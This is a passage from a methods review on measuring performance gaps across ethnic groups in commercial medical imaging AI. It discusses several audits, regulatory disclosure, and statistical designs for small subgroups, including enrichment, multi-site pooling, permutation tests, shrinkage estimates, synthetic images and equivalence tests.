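An odds ratio of 1.5 means an increase of less than 50% in the false-positive rate, although Diagnostic Imaging's headline presents it as 50% more false positives. If 10% of White women had a false positive, their odds would be 1 to 9. The odds for Black women would then be 1.5 to 9, which is a rate of 14.3%, or 43% more. If the rate for White women were 20%, the rate for Black women would be 27%, or 36% more.

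The audit gives neither sensitivity nor AUC, because both require women with cancer. It therefore can't show whether the product ranks Black women's scans less accurately or only gives them higher scores. If the false positive rates were 10% for White women and 14.3% for Black women, the product detected 70% of cancers in White women, and scores followed bell curves of equal width, the AUC for White women would be 0.90. If Black women's scores were higher by the same amount with and without cancer, their AUC would also be 0.90 and the product would detect 77% of their cancers. If it detected only 70% of their cancers, their AUC would be 0.87. The Duke data fit both cases equally well, but a higher threshold for Black women would equalize both false positive rates and sensitivity only if the AUCs were equal.

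Excluding women with cancer was a sensible choice for measuring false positives. With 1,261 Black women and a false-positive rate of 14%, the margin of error is about two percentage points. If five in every 1,000 screened women have cancer, a random sample of the same size would include about six cancers, far too few to estimate sensitivity reliably.

The gap probably isn't inherent to mammograms. Woo and colleagues found that race had no significant effect on their research network's false positives after adjusting for age and breast density, though they tested patches of images, not whole examinations. In one of the false positives at Duke, the product gave a 59-year-old Black woman a case score of 96 out of 100 because of calcium deposits in her blood vessels. If such deposits explained many of the false positives, retraining the product to ignore them might narrow the gap, but one example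 can't establish that.

Nguyen and colleagues warn that relying on the product could lead clinics to recall Black women for further tests too often. The number of unnecessary recalls would depend on how radiologists respond to the scores, which the audit did not measure.

### Eight eye-screening products in London

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy. Screening programmes photograph patients' eyes to catch it before it causes blindness. In *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*, Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues (2025) invited 25 companies to submit software for an independent test, and eight accepted. The test used 1.2 million images from all screening visits in North East London in 2021 and 2022, none of which the companies had used for training.

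Of the 201,438 visits with complete grades, 64,023 were by White patients, 34,058 by Black patients and 78,415 by South Asian patients. The reference label was the final grade from a process with up to three human graders. The table shows how often each product flagged patients who needed hospital referral and how often it flagged those who did not. The sensitivities exclude images that the human graders could not assess.

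| Product | Sensitivity: White / Black / South Asian | False positive rate: White / Black / South Asian |
|---|---|---|
| DRISTi 2.0 | 91.0% / 83.9% / 86.4% | 54.4% / 37.8% / 38.5% |
| EyeArt 3.0.0 | 97.8% / 98.5% / 98.3% | 35.8% / 48.1% / 39.7% |
| Eyecheckup AI | 96.4% / 94.2% / 96.1% | 62.4% / 56.7% / 60.3% |
| MONA | 82.5% / 84.0% / 84.6% | 10.0% / 16.3% / 15.1% |
| NEC | 99.1% / 98.2% / 98.6% | 70.5% / 69.3% / 68.9% |
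| OphtAI 2.3 | 92.4% / 87.4% / 89.3% | 25.2% / 26.7% / 25.5% |
| Remidio | 87.8% / 85.3% / 87.1% | 17.2% / 21.8% / 19.7% |
| Retmarker | 87.6% / 80.3% / 82.8% | 32.5% / 23.6% / 19.4% |

Unlike the Duke audit, these results include both false negatives and false positives, so they can be used to assess how well the software ranks patients. DRISTi detected a smaller share of disease cases in Black patients than in White patients but also raised far fewer false alarms. If scores follow normal distributions with equal variance, its rates correspond to an AUC of 0.82 for Black patients and 0.81 for White patients, so this is mostly a threshold difference. Retmarker shows the same pattern.

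OphtAI missed more disease in Black patients than in White patients and raised slightly more false alarms in them. Under the same assumption, its AUCs are 0.89 for Black patients and 0.93 for White patients. Remidio's rates imply a similar gap, with AUCs of 0.90 and 0.93. Both gaps look like differences in how well the products rank patients. The products do not all disadvantage the same group in the same way, so a hospital would learn little about one product from an audit of another.

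Differences in the mix of patients could explain part of these gaps. Some patients who did not need referral had mild retinopathy, and EyeArt flagged 84.5% of patients with mild retinopathy but only 26.4% of those with no visible disease. A group with a larger share of mild retinopathy among patients who did not need referral will therefore have a higher false positive rate, even if the product flags each stage of the disease at the same rate in every group. This would also lower the AUC implied by the rates.

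Rudnicka and colleagues conclude that performance was equitable across population groups. Their results support this well for moderate to severe disease, where all eight products had an overall sensitivity above 95% and most gaps between groups were under two percentage points. They attribute the larger gaps in sensitivity across all grades that need referral to the mildest of those grades, in which early retinopathy has reached the centre of the retina. They describe gaps in false positive rate as typically below 10 points, which fits most of the products, but the gap between ethnic groups was 17 points for DRISTi, 13 for Retmarker and 12 for EyeArt. These false alarms do limited harm in the intended use, because flagged images go to a human grader before any hospital referral.

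Rudnicka and colleagues chose the audit's size in advance so that they could measure sensitivity to proliferative retinopathy, the rarest and most dangerous stage, with a set precision in the three main ethnic groups. They required the lower limits of the groups' confidence intervals to differ by no more than one percentage point, which meant including about 200,000 visits. For all referable disease, the intervals extend only about one point either side of each sensitivity measured in Black people. Some people were screened twice, but even if both visits always gave the same result, the intervals would be only about a third wider.

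The main weakness is that 17 of the 25 companies did not take part, and a company that expected a poor result had a reason to stay away. *Comparing AI Models for Diabetic Retinopathy Detection*, from the International Centre for Eye Health, describes another independent test, in which researchers compared MONA, OphtAI, Remidio and a fourth product on the same images from Tanzania. The results help a clinic in Tanzania choose between products, but comparing them with the London figures would not isolate the effect of ethnicity, since the cameras, clinics and stage of disease may also differ.

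### How many studies report results by ethnicity

Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, looked for every peer-reviewed test of a commercial radiology product published since 2010. Their November 2024 search found 545 studies of 252 products. Of these studies, 392 gave the number of patients by sex, age or race, and 77 of those also gave the product's performance in the same groups.

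Only 45 studies reported the racial or ethnic mix of their patients, and 12 of those acknowledged that most patients came from a single group. Just eight studies (1.5% of the total), including the Duke audit, reported both patient numbers and performance by race or ethnicity.

Walston and colleagues found no evidence that reporting of group results had become more common over time. They also found no link with company funding, but the odds ratio of 1.01 has an interval from 0.49 to 1.92, so company-funded studies could have anywhere from about half to nearly twice the odds of reporting group results. One author ran the search and entered the data, with no second reader to catch missed studies.

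### What an overall sensitivity can hide

The supplement by Walston and colleagues calculates the lowest sensitivity that a product could have in one group, given its sensitivity overall. If S is the overall sensitivity and x is the group's share of the patients, then

minimum sensitivity = 1 − (1 − S) / x

This assumes that every diseased patient the product misses belongs to the group. A product with a sensitivity of 90% misses 100 of 1,000 diseased patients. If 140 of the 1,000 are Asian and all 100 misses are among them, the product finds 40 of the 140, a sensitivity of 29% for Asian patients. The table applies the formula to each group's typical share of the datasets in the review.

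| Group | Typical share of patients | Minimum sensitivity if the overall figure is 90% | Minimum sensitivity if the overall figure is 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 64.8% | 85% | 92% |
| Asian | 14.0% | 29% | 64% |
| Black | 9.8% | 0% | 49% |
| Hispanic | 6.8% | 0% | 26% |

The formula requires the group's share of diseased patients, which may differ from its share of the whole cohort. If Asian patients were 14% of the cohort but 10% of the diseased patients, their minimum possible sensitivity at an overall sensitivity of 90% would be zero.

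These minimums are arithmetic limits, and real gaps are likely to be much smaller. The largest sensitivity gap between White and Black patients in the London audit was about seven points. The formula is useful for rebutting claims that a high overall sensitivity proves a product works for everyone.

### How many diseased patients a comparison needs

The review's other formula gives the number of diseased patients needed in each of two equal groups to detect a difference in sensitivity:

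n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the sensitivities in the two groups and p is their average. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power. For sensitivities of 95% and 85%, the terms in the square brackets are 0.832 and 0.351, which add up to 1.183. Squaring this gives 1.399, and dividing by 0.10² gives 139.9. Each group therefore needs about 140 diseased patients (Walston and colleagues round down to 139). If 10% of patients have the disease, each group needs 1,399 patients, or about 2,800 in all.

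Walston and colleagues call this a Wilson confidence interval equation, but it is the standard power calculation for comparing two proportions. The 5% precision they describe corresponds to a ten-point gap, with one group at 95% and the other at 85%. Detecting a five-point gap takes about 563 diseased patients per group, four times as many as a ten-point gap does.

In breast screening, if five women in 1,000 have cancer, 140 cancers would require about 28,000 women from each group.

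The supplement also gives an equation for groups of unequal size, but it assigns the result to the wrong group. Suppose a minority makes up 14% of the diseased patients, and sensitivity is 85% in the minority and 95% in everyone else. The equation gives 89, which is the number of diseased patients needed in the minority, alongside about 546 in the majority. The supplement instead treats 89 as the number for the majority, which would leave 14 or 15 in the minority. A study of that size would usually miss a gap of ten points. With the correct assignment and a prevalence of 10%, the study needs about 6,400 patients in all.

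### Tuberculosis software and other small audits

Walston and colleagues applied the equal-groups formula to products that detect tuberculosis on chest X-rays, because studies of these products usually report prevalence. They judged that 14 of 21 datasets (67%) were probably too small to compare men with women. One had 1,232 patients but needed about 2,800. They did not assess comparisons by ethnicity, which would usually be harder because ethnic minorities tend to supply a smaller share of the patients than either men or women do.

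Some newer audits are still small. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) tested the tuberculosis product CAD4TB at Indonesia's national referral hospital, which serves a demographically diverse population. Of 3,254 patients with X-rays, only 600 had sputum test results for tuberculosis, and 46 of those were positive. A comparison of equal groups needs 140 positive patients in each group, about three times the study's total.

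Small audits often report that race made no significant difference. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* describes three trials of AEYE-DS, which screens for the same eye disease as the London products. In one trial, sensitivity was 92.98% (53 of 57 diseased patients), and no demographic factor had a significant effect on it. The confidence interval for all 57 patients runs from 83% to 97%, and dividing them by race and ethnicity leaves groups too small to reveal anything but a very large gap.

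*Performance of an Artificial Intelligence Support System on Screening Mammography Cases* found no significant difference by race and ethnicity in the sensitivity or specificity of mammography software among 202 patients who later had a biopsy. The researchers call for larger studies before anyone concludes that the software works equally well for all groups.

A British breast-screening study, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026), tested whether the software was worse than the first human reader within each group, with a margin of five percentage points set in advance. The software and the reader assessed the same women's images, so much of the sampling error cancels out in the comparison.

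The software stayed within the margin on specificity for every ethnic group. For women of mixed ethnicity, however, its sensitivity was 4.8 points lower than the reader's (interval from 16 points lower to no difference), so it failed the test. This group had 1,132 women and few cancers. One extra missed cancer among 21 would produce a difference of this size, so the result is weak evidence of a real problem. The test also does not directly measure gaps between groups, because software can match the reader in every group and still miss a larger share of cancers in one of them if the reader does too.

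Other studies lack the data to compare ethnic groups. *Performance of breast cancer risk prediction algorithms across mammography systems* used full records from two British screening sites, but these included ethnicity for fewer than 30% of the women, so the researchers made no comparison. Recruiting more women would not have helped without better recording of ethnicity.

### What US device summaries disclose

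When the FDA authorises a device, it publishes a summary of the evidence, which is often the only public information about how the company tested the device. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) covers the summaries of all 168 machine learning devices that the agency authorised in 2024, 125 of them for radiology. Sex appeared in 73 of the 168 summaries (43.5%) and race or ethnicity in 26 (15.5%).

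In an earlier survey of 692 devices authorised between 1995 and 2023, 3.6% reported race or ethnicity. That is about 25 devices, roughly as many as in 2024 alone. Disclosure has improved, but these counts cover the racial mix of test patients, and a summary can include that mix without reporting how well the device worked in any group. Only 49 of the 168 summaries gave both sensitivity and specificity, even for all patients combined.

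An earlier survey found similarly little demographic reporting. *Do AI validation studies leave out key information?*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, reports that study participants' demographics were disclosed for 4% of 151 imaging algorithms cleared between 2008 and 2021.

Most devices reach the US market through the 510(k) pathway, in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Of the 168 devices authorised in 2024, 159 took this route. A company can therefore bring a new device to market by showing that it is equivalent to an older one whose performance was never tested by ethnicity.

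AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* reports that the FDA had authorised 1,357 AI devices by December 5, 2025, 1,059 of them for radiology. It describes a study in which the research group MIT Critical Data linked only 34 of these devices to a registered prospective trial, one that follows patients forward in time. In 62% of the studies behind the devices, the group found small, uniform samples and few subgroup analyses.

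### What regulators and reporting guidelines ask for

FDA authorisation and the CE mark, which a device needs for sale in the European Union, both show that a product performs acceptably for its intended use. Walston and colleagues point out that neither shows that a product performs equally well across ethnic groups, and that neither system requires companies to publish the evidence in a peer-reviewed journal.

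In 2021 the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts jointly issued ten nonbinding principles for machine learning in medical devices, which include using representative data and monitoring products after release. Derek Nguyen, who led the Duke audit, said in May 2024 that the FDA did not require diverse datasets for validation. Draft FDA guidance from January 2025 recommended reporting performance by characteristics such as race and ethnicity, but FDA guidance is not binding either.

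*Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias* (Runquist, November 2026) describes federal requirements as narrowing and focuses on the hospital leaders who decide what to buy. It provides a checklist for auditing products before purchase and contract clauses that hospitals can adapt. This approach could work for large hospital systems with bargaining power, and Runquist proposes a lighter version for small ones.

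The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires training and test data for high-risk systems to be sufficiently representative of the people on whom the systems will be used. Its original timetable applied this requirement to medical devices only from August 2027, so manufacturers did not yet have to meet it in December 2026.

In England, the eye-screening programme expects human graders to have a sensitivity above 85% and a specificity above 80%, but these targets are for all patients together. The researchers in the London audit set the one-point limit on differences in precision between ethnic groups.

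TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, is the main guideline for journal articles on prediction models. Under it, authors should justify the size of their study and report performance with confidence intervals, including for important subgroups. If they did, readers could spot small subgroups by their wide intervals.

None of these documents sets a minimum number of patients per ethnic group. MIT Critical Data has proposed that every device undergo a trial of at least 2,000 patients after clearance, with subgroup analyses planned in advance, but that number is for the whole trial. In a trial of 2,000, a group that made up 14% of the patients would include about 28 with the disease at a prevalence of 10%. Detecting even a ten-point gap in sensitivity takes about 89 such patients.

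## Study designs for small groups

Since no regulator sets a minimum group size, evaluators must decide what to do about a group with ten diseased patients. They can find more diseased patients from that group, analyse the ones they have more carefully, or use assumptions to compensate for the missing patients. Only finding more patients reduces the uncertainty without relying on an assumption that may be false.

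### Choosing patients for the test set

Most test sets are random samples of a hospital's patients, so they contain few minority patients with the disease. An evaluator can instead fix the numbers of diseased and healthy patients in advance, taking every available minority patient with the disease and a random sample of those without it. At a prevalence of 2%, 300 random patients include about six with the disease, and the standard error of an AUC of 0.85 is about 0.10. With 100 diseased and 200 healthy patients, it is 0.026. Finding the 100 still requires searching the records of about 5,000 people from the group, but only 300 images need expert reading, so a panel of radiologists can check every label.

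This kind of enrichment leaves the AUC, sensitivity and false positive rate unchanged on average if the evaluator samples at random from the diseased patients and from the healthy ones. It changes accuracy, because the prevalence is artificial. The method fails if the search finds only patients whom doctors have already diagnosed, since that leaves out the subtle cases. It also fails if the extra minority patients come from a different clinic.

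To demonstrate their toolbox, meval, Sutariya and Petersen built an enriched test set from MIMIC-CXR. They kept one frontal X-ray per patient to avoid repeated images, which left 41,168. From these they drew up to 35 positive images for each of 11 labels in each of the five largest racial groups. The test set had only 1,757 images because some counted towards several labels and some combinations of race and label had fewer than 35. They trained a DenseNet on most of the remaining X-rays.

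When a combination had fewer than 35 positive images, all of them went into the test set, leaving none for training. The test set also differs from the hospital's patient population, because rare diseases are far more common in it and each patient is represented by the X-ray with the most disease labels. The network's average AUC was 0.84 on the validation data and 0.79 on the test set. The test set is therefore better suited to comparing groups than to predicting how the network would perform in the hospital.

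For the "no finding" label, Sutariya and Petersen found a significant gap between racial groups in specificity but not in AUC. Specificity here is the share of ill patients whom the network does not call healthy. The ROC curves for White and Black patients were similar, but the shared threshold fell at different points on them, which is consistent with a threshold shift between the groups.

The AUC result is weaker than it looks. A typical group in this test set has about 35 clear X-rays and 316 abnormal ones. Specificity depends on the abnormal X-rays, but the small number of clear ones limits the precision of the AUC. At an AUC of 0.80, a group would have to score about 0.13 above or below everyone else to reach the study's 1% significance level, even before correction for multiple tests. An evaluator interested only in this label could have included 117 clear X-rays per group without using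 more images, which would cut the standard error of each group's AUC from 0.046 to 0.027.

### Using several hospitals

A single hospital may never have enough patients from a small group. Merging patients from several hospitals into one test set can make a difference between hospitals look like a gap between ethnic groups, as happened with the combined Boston and Stanford X-rays. Calculating the gap within each hospital and then averaging the gaps is safer.

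Suppose four hospitals each have 200 minority patients, 40 of them with the disease, and 2,000 majority patients. Each hospital's AUC gap has a margin of error of ±0.08, and the average of the four has a margin of ±0.04. The average is a fair summary if the gap is similar at all four hospitals. If the model works badly for the minority in one hospital and well in the other three, the average hides the problem, so each hospital's gap belongs in the report too. A hospital that treats only one of the groups adds nothing to the comparison.

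When combining AUCs across hospitals, analysts often give more weight to hospitals with smaller standard errors. But a hospital with two diseased minority patients can easily have an AUC of 1.0 and an estimated standard error of zero, which would give it infinite weight. Weighting by the number of diseased patients avoids this.

Hospitals can do this analysis without sharing images. Each one can run the same unchanged model on its own patients and send back, for each group, the numbers of diseased and healthy patients, the AUC with its standard error, and the counts of correct and wrong decisions at the shared threshold. Every hospital could run the same analysis with the meval toolbox, which needs only a table of predictions, labels and patient characteristics. The results are comparable only if the hospitals define the disease and the ethnic groups in the same way, which is hard to check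 remotely. Privacy rules can also stop a hospital from releasing very small counts, which are the ones the study is meant to collect.

Researchers can compare groups within hospitals only if the data include the hospital site. Carey reports in *Radiologists offer roadmap for measuring and addressing AI bias* that a team led by the radiologist Paul Yi wants datasets to include the site, the imaging view, the scanner's brand and model, and whether the patient was an inpatient.

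### Permutation tests

A permutation test finds out how large a gap chance would produce by shuffling the group labels. The version in meval is a studentized test, meaning that it divides every gap by its standard error:

1. Calculate the AUC gap between the group and everyone else, and divide it by its estimated standard error.
2. Shuffle the group labels among the patients, keeping each patient's images, scores and disease label together. The group stays the same size, but its members are now random.
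3. Calculate the gap in the shuffled data and divide it by a standard error estimated from the shuffled data.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 perhaps 1,000 times.
5. The p value is the share of shuffled results that are at least as far from zero as the real one.

As with the bootstrap, the unit has to be the patient, not the image.

A studentized permutation test divides the gap between groups by its standard error, which matters when the groups differ in prevalence. DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests*, simulated two groups of 200 people, with the condition present in 80% of one group and 20% of the other. The classifier missed 10% of positive cases in both groups, so there was no true gap. At the 5% level, a plain permutation test reported a gap in 12% of the simulations, a basic bootstrap in 11%, and the studentized test in 4.9%.

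The plain test fails because shuffling evens out the prevalence between groups. In the real data, the two miss rates come from about 160 and 40 positive cases, so their difference has a standard error of 0.053. After shuffling, each group has about 100 positive cases, and the standard error drops to 0.042. The test therefore compares the real gap with a range of chance gaps that is too narrow. If the smaller group had the higher prevalence, the range could instead be too wide and hide a real gap.

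Another remedy is to shuffle patients between the groups separately for the diseased and the healthy. This gives exact false alarm rates in groups of any size, provided that diseased patients have the same distribution of scores in both groups and healthy patients do too. A threshold difference breaks that condition, so the test can't cleanly separate it from a ranking difference.

The studentized test is only approximate, and it becomes more accurate as the sample grows. In the simulation, the smaller set of positive cases had about 40 people. With only ten people in that set, some shuffles will produce an AUC of 1.0 and an estimated standard error of zero. The test statistic then can't be calculated, because it is divided by the standard error.

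Comparing each group with all other patients keeps the number of tests down, but those patients may include another group on which the classifier also performs poorly, which makes the gap look smaller. Pooling groups with different score levels can also lower the AUC of the comparison group. In the toy example, groups A and B each have an AUC of 0.75, but their pooled AUC is 0.73 (35 of 48 pairs), so a third group with an AUC of 0.75 would appear to do better than the other two.

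For groups defined by two characteristics, meval compares patients who differ on both. For example, it compares women under 25 with men aged 25 or over and leaves out younger men and older women, so a gap could come from sex, age or the combination.

### Shrinking the majority to the size of the minority

Liang, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Unbiasing Fairness Evaluation of Radiology AI Model*, used a different method to measure the effect of chance. They trained two networks to detect cardiovascular disease on chest CT scans from a large American lung cancer screening trial. The test set had 371 scans of Black participants and more than 12,000 of White participants. They drew 10,000 random samples of 371 scans from the White group and checked where the Black group's result fell among the results for those samples.

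One network had an accuracy of 0.776 for Black participants, compared with an average of 0.846 across the White samples (standard deviation 0.018). This gap was significant (p = 0.0001), but the other network's gap, 0.825 against 0.851, was not (p = 0.08). Comparing against White samples is sound and easy to explain, but it assumes that accuracy varies by chance as much for 371 scans from Black participants as for 371 scans from White participants. The 371 scans from Black participants also probably came from only about 96 people, since each person had almost four scans on average. If all scans of one person gave the same result, even the larger gap would be just under two standard errors.

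The method goes wrong when Liang and colleagues apply it to ROC curves. They tested each of the 10,000 White samples against the same 371 Black scans and counted how often the networks performed significantly better for each group. Performance was better for White participants in more than 2,300 samples for each network, and for Black participants in 22. A further test on these counts gave p values below 10⁻¹⁵, and they concluded that both networks were unfair.

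The 10,000 tests are not independent, because they all use the same Black participants. If those participants' scans happened to be slightly harder than average, nearly every test would be skewed in the same direction. The AUC gaps were only 0.023 and 0.022, less than one standard error for a group of this size. When the researchers replaced the Black group with 100 random sets of White participants, some sets still produced a very large number of significant results. They attributed this to unusually hard cases, but it also means that the procedure can report a gap between groups of the same race.

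### Borrowing information from other groups

A hierarchical model treats the groups' true AUCs as varying around a common average. It estimates each group's AUC partly from its own patients and partly from that average, and the fewer patients a group has, the more the average counts. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, use a standard formula of this kind:

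estimate = average + τ² / (τ² + SE²) × (observed AUC − average)

Here τ is the typical distance between a group's true AUC and the average, and SE is the standard error of the group's observed AUC. Suppose the average is 0.85, τ is 0.03 and a group has an observed AUC of 0.75.

| Positive images in the group | Standard error | Weight on the group's own data | Estimated AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.080 | 12% | 0.838 |
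| 40 | 0.040 | 36% | 0.814 |
| 400 | 0.0125 | 85% | 0.765 |

If the groups really differ this little, the estimate for the group with ten positive images has a typical error of 0.028, compared with 0.080 for the AUC calculated from that group's images alone. Nearly all of this improvement comes from the assumption that the groups are similar, because giving every group an AUC of 0.85 without looking at its data would have a typical error of 0.030.

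If the true AUC of this small group is 0.75, the model's estimate will still average about 0.84, which turns a gap of 0.10 into one of about 0.01. This is the most serious failure for a fairness audit, because the model hides gaps most effectively in the smallest group. The estimate of τ is also uncertain, since four or five groups provide little information about how much groups vary. When the observed gaps are no larger than chance would produce, the formula sets τ to zero and gives every group the same AUC, which a reader could easily mistake for proof of equality.

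Herlihy and colleagues tested methods that borrow information across groups, using a model that predicts whether diabetes patients will return to hospital within 30 days. They split samples of 5,000 admissions into 32 groups by race, age and sex, nearly half of which had fewer than 25 patients. They took each group's performance in the full data of about 74,000 admissions as its true performance. The methods were much more accurate than estimating each group separately, especially for groups of 25 or fewer.

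Their own method fits a regression across groups, so its estimate for Hispanic women over 80, of whom there were six in one sample, also uses data from other Hispanic patients and other women of that age. It would miss a problem that affects only that combination of ethnicity, sex and age. Its confidence intervals were reliable and up to 20% narrower than ordinary ones, roughly the reduction that one and a half times as many patients would give. They know of no standard way to calculate an interval for the simpler formula above.

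Miller, Gatys and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based metrics*, model the classifier's scores instead of its AUC. They fit curves to the scores of sick and healthy patients, let similar groups share information about the shape of these curves, and calculate each group's AUC from them. They also check whether the curves predict unseen scores as well as a smoothed version of the group's own scores does. If the curves predict worse and no better model can be found, they advise using only the group's own data. In their experiments, the method did better than separate estimates in small groups. Herlihy and colleagues found that it was less accurate than the other borrowing methods and that its intervals missed the true value too often.

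Borrowing information across groups helps evaluators decide which groups to investigate first, because it stops a group of 20 patients from ranking last by chance. It can't show that a small group has no gap. Evaluators who use it should report each group's own AUC and interval next to the adjusted estimate.

### Testing on artificial images

Some researchers enlarge small groups with artificial images generated by a neural network. Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, adapted a general image generator to produce chest CT slices for a requested age, sex and COVID-19 status. They then tested whether artificial slices could replace real ones when comparing ten groups defined by sex and age. The study didn't cover ethnicity.

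One study tested the same classifiers on 16,761 real slices from 187 patients, on 71,037 artificial slices, and on 71,037 real slices from 746 other patients, which served as the truth. It measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for guessing. In groups with fewer than 1,500 slices in the small real set, the average error was 0.183 for that set and 0.081 for the artificial set. In larger groups the small real set was more accurate, with errors of 0.070 compared with 0.178 for the artificial set. The artificial set put the seven groups that could be ranked in the correct order.

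This support is weaker than it appears. The generator was trained on 62,829 real slices, about 72% of the pool from which the researchers later drew both real test sets, so its training data included many of the slices used as ground truth. An evaluator with only a small test set couldn't train such a generator, and one with 62,829 spare real slices could test on them directly. The generator also followed age instructions poorly. A separate network recognised the requested age group in only 33% to 37% of the artificial slices, when guessing would give 20%.

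A result on artificial images is valid only if the generator shows the disease as it looks in the group, with a realistic share of subtle cases. The images must match their labels, and the classifier must respond to them as it does to real images. These conditions must hold equally well for every group, because a generator that depicts one group poorly will create a gap even if the classifier is fair. Checking them requires real images from the small group, which the evaluator lacks. Ibrahim and colleagues checked the generator against a large real set, but their result may not apply to a group with very few images in the generator's training data.

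Generating more artificial images does not reduce the uncertainty that comes from having few real patients. If a generator learned what a disease looks like in one ethnic group from ten patients, an evaluator can produce 10,000 images and get a very narrow confidence interval, but that interval does not include the uncertainty from relying on only ten patients.

*Towards Facilitated Fairness Assessment of AI-based Skin Lesion Classifiers* (2025) describes a generator that produces skin lesion images with chosen characteristics for balanced test sets. Yi's team sees promise in artificial datasets but considers the technology still in development, according to Physics World's *AI algorithms in radiology*.

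### Showing that a gap is small

An evaluator needs an equivalence test to show that a gap is too small to matter. The test assumes that the gap is at least as large as a margin set in advance, and the evaluator needs enough evidence to reject that assumption. The usual procedure runs two one-sided tests, one to rule out a gap below the negative margin and one to rule out a gap above the positive margin. Running both at the 5% level is equivalent to checking that the gap's 90% confidence interval, rather than the usual 95% one, lies inside the margins.

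Suppose the margin is 0.05 and the observed AUC gap between two groups is 0.015. With 2,000 patients in each group, 400 of them diseased, the 90% interval runs from −0.014 to 0.044 and the model passes. If one group has only 50 patients, 10 of them diseased, the interval runs from −0.118 to 0.148 and the model fails. An ordinary test would find no significant gap in either case.

An equivalence test requires a large sample. If the true gap is zero, an 80% chance of passing with a margin of 0.05 requires about 2,150 patients in each group, 430 of them diseased. A model with a true gap of 0.02 would pass such a study only 54% of the time, even though that gap is well inside the margin. With a margin of 0.10 and 2,000 majority patients, the study needs only about 310 minority patients, 62 of them diseased. But a model could then pass with a gap of nearly 0.10, which is large, and a company could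 choose a wide margin just to pass.

A margin in sensitivity is easier to justify than one in AUC, because a margin of five percentage points allows up to five more missed cases per 100 diseased patients. At a sensitivity of 90%, that margin requires about 620 diseased patients per group. An evaluator also needs to test sensitivity and the false positive rate separately, since groups with equal AUCs can still have different error rates at the same threshold. To support a claim that no group has an important gap, every group has to pass its tests. This needs no correction for multiple tests, but each extra group makes it harder for all of them to pass.

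Other fields already use equivalence tests to compare groups. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) reports tests of an audio detector on speakers of different sexes, ages and regions. The detector passed a comparison only if the 99% interval for the difference in accuracy lay within two percentage points of zero. The researchers also split recordings at random into halves of 1,280. The interval could still be wider than the margin, even though no real difference could exist between the halves.

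*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) points out that large datasets have the opposite problem. With enough data, an ordinary significance test will flag a gap too small to matter, while an equivalence test becomes more likely to pass a model whose gap is within the margin. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) recommends reporting the interval with the margin so that readers can apply a stricter one. Its tests compare repeated training runs, not groups of patients, but the advice applies to both.

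### Groups too small to analyse

Even with good methods, some groups will have only one or two diseased patients, and researchers tend to leave these groups out or merge them with others. *Diffusion-synthesized Chest X-rays improve fairness and diagnostic performance* (Rehman, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reported that the AUC gap among White, Black and Asian patients shrank from 0.062 to 0.010 as the share of artificial images used to train chest X-ray classifiers rose from 0% to 100%. The study excluded American Indian and Alaska Native patients, among others, because there were too few.

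It is reasonable not to calculate an AUC for a tiny group, but the study's claim of improved fairness then covers only the three remaining groups. The exclusion is especially awkward because artificial images are supposed to help groups with little data. The study also calculated its confidence intervals by resampling images instead of patients, so they are probably too narrow for the included groups.

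Merging small groups keeps their patients in the analysis but can hide poor performance in one of them. If a product finds 28 of 30 diseased patients in one community and 5 of 10 in another, its sensitivity in the merged group is 83% (33 of 40), even though it missed half of the cases in the second community. Merging is defensible when the evaluator decides on it before seeing the results and publishes the separate counts.

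Counts for small groups are worth publishing even when they prove nothing alone, because a reviewer can combine them across hospitals. If ten hospitals each report that a classifier found one of two tumours in a group, the combined result is ten of twenty. Reviewers can't calculate this if the hospitals leave the group out of their reports.

Yi and his colleagues argue for more detailed categories in *Pitfalls and Best Practices in Evaluation of AI Algorithmic Biases in Radiology* (2025). According to RSNA's *Radiologists Share Tips to Prevent AI Bias* (2025), they want datasets to report at least age, sex or gender, race and ethnicity, with the last two kept separate. Yi's team had earlier found that only 17% of 23 public chest X-ray datasets reported race or ethnicity. Detailed categories make each group smaller, so it makes sense to record ethnicity in detail and decide in advance which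 groups are large enough to test.

Yi's team also recommends that researchers and companies document their thresholds and distinguish statistical from clinical significance. For datasets without race labels, RSNA describes a method that uses a network's predictions of patients' demographics to calculate an upper limit on the gap, not an estimate of it.

### What a group table should report

A table of results by ethnic group should let readers judge every gap for themselves. It needs:

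- how the hospital recorded ethnicity, and how many patients have no record
- the numbers of patients, diseased patients and images in every group, including groups too small to analyse
- the AUC, sensitivity and false positive rate of each group, with 95% intervals that treat patients, not images, as the independent units
- the threshold, and the data used to choose it
- the gap from a comparison group named in advance, with its own interval, and for a best-to-worst gap the size expected by chance
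- the gaps within each hospital, if there are several
- the number of comparisons made, including unreported ones, and the correction used
- the margin for an important gap, if the evaluator claims that the groups are equal
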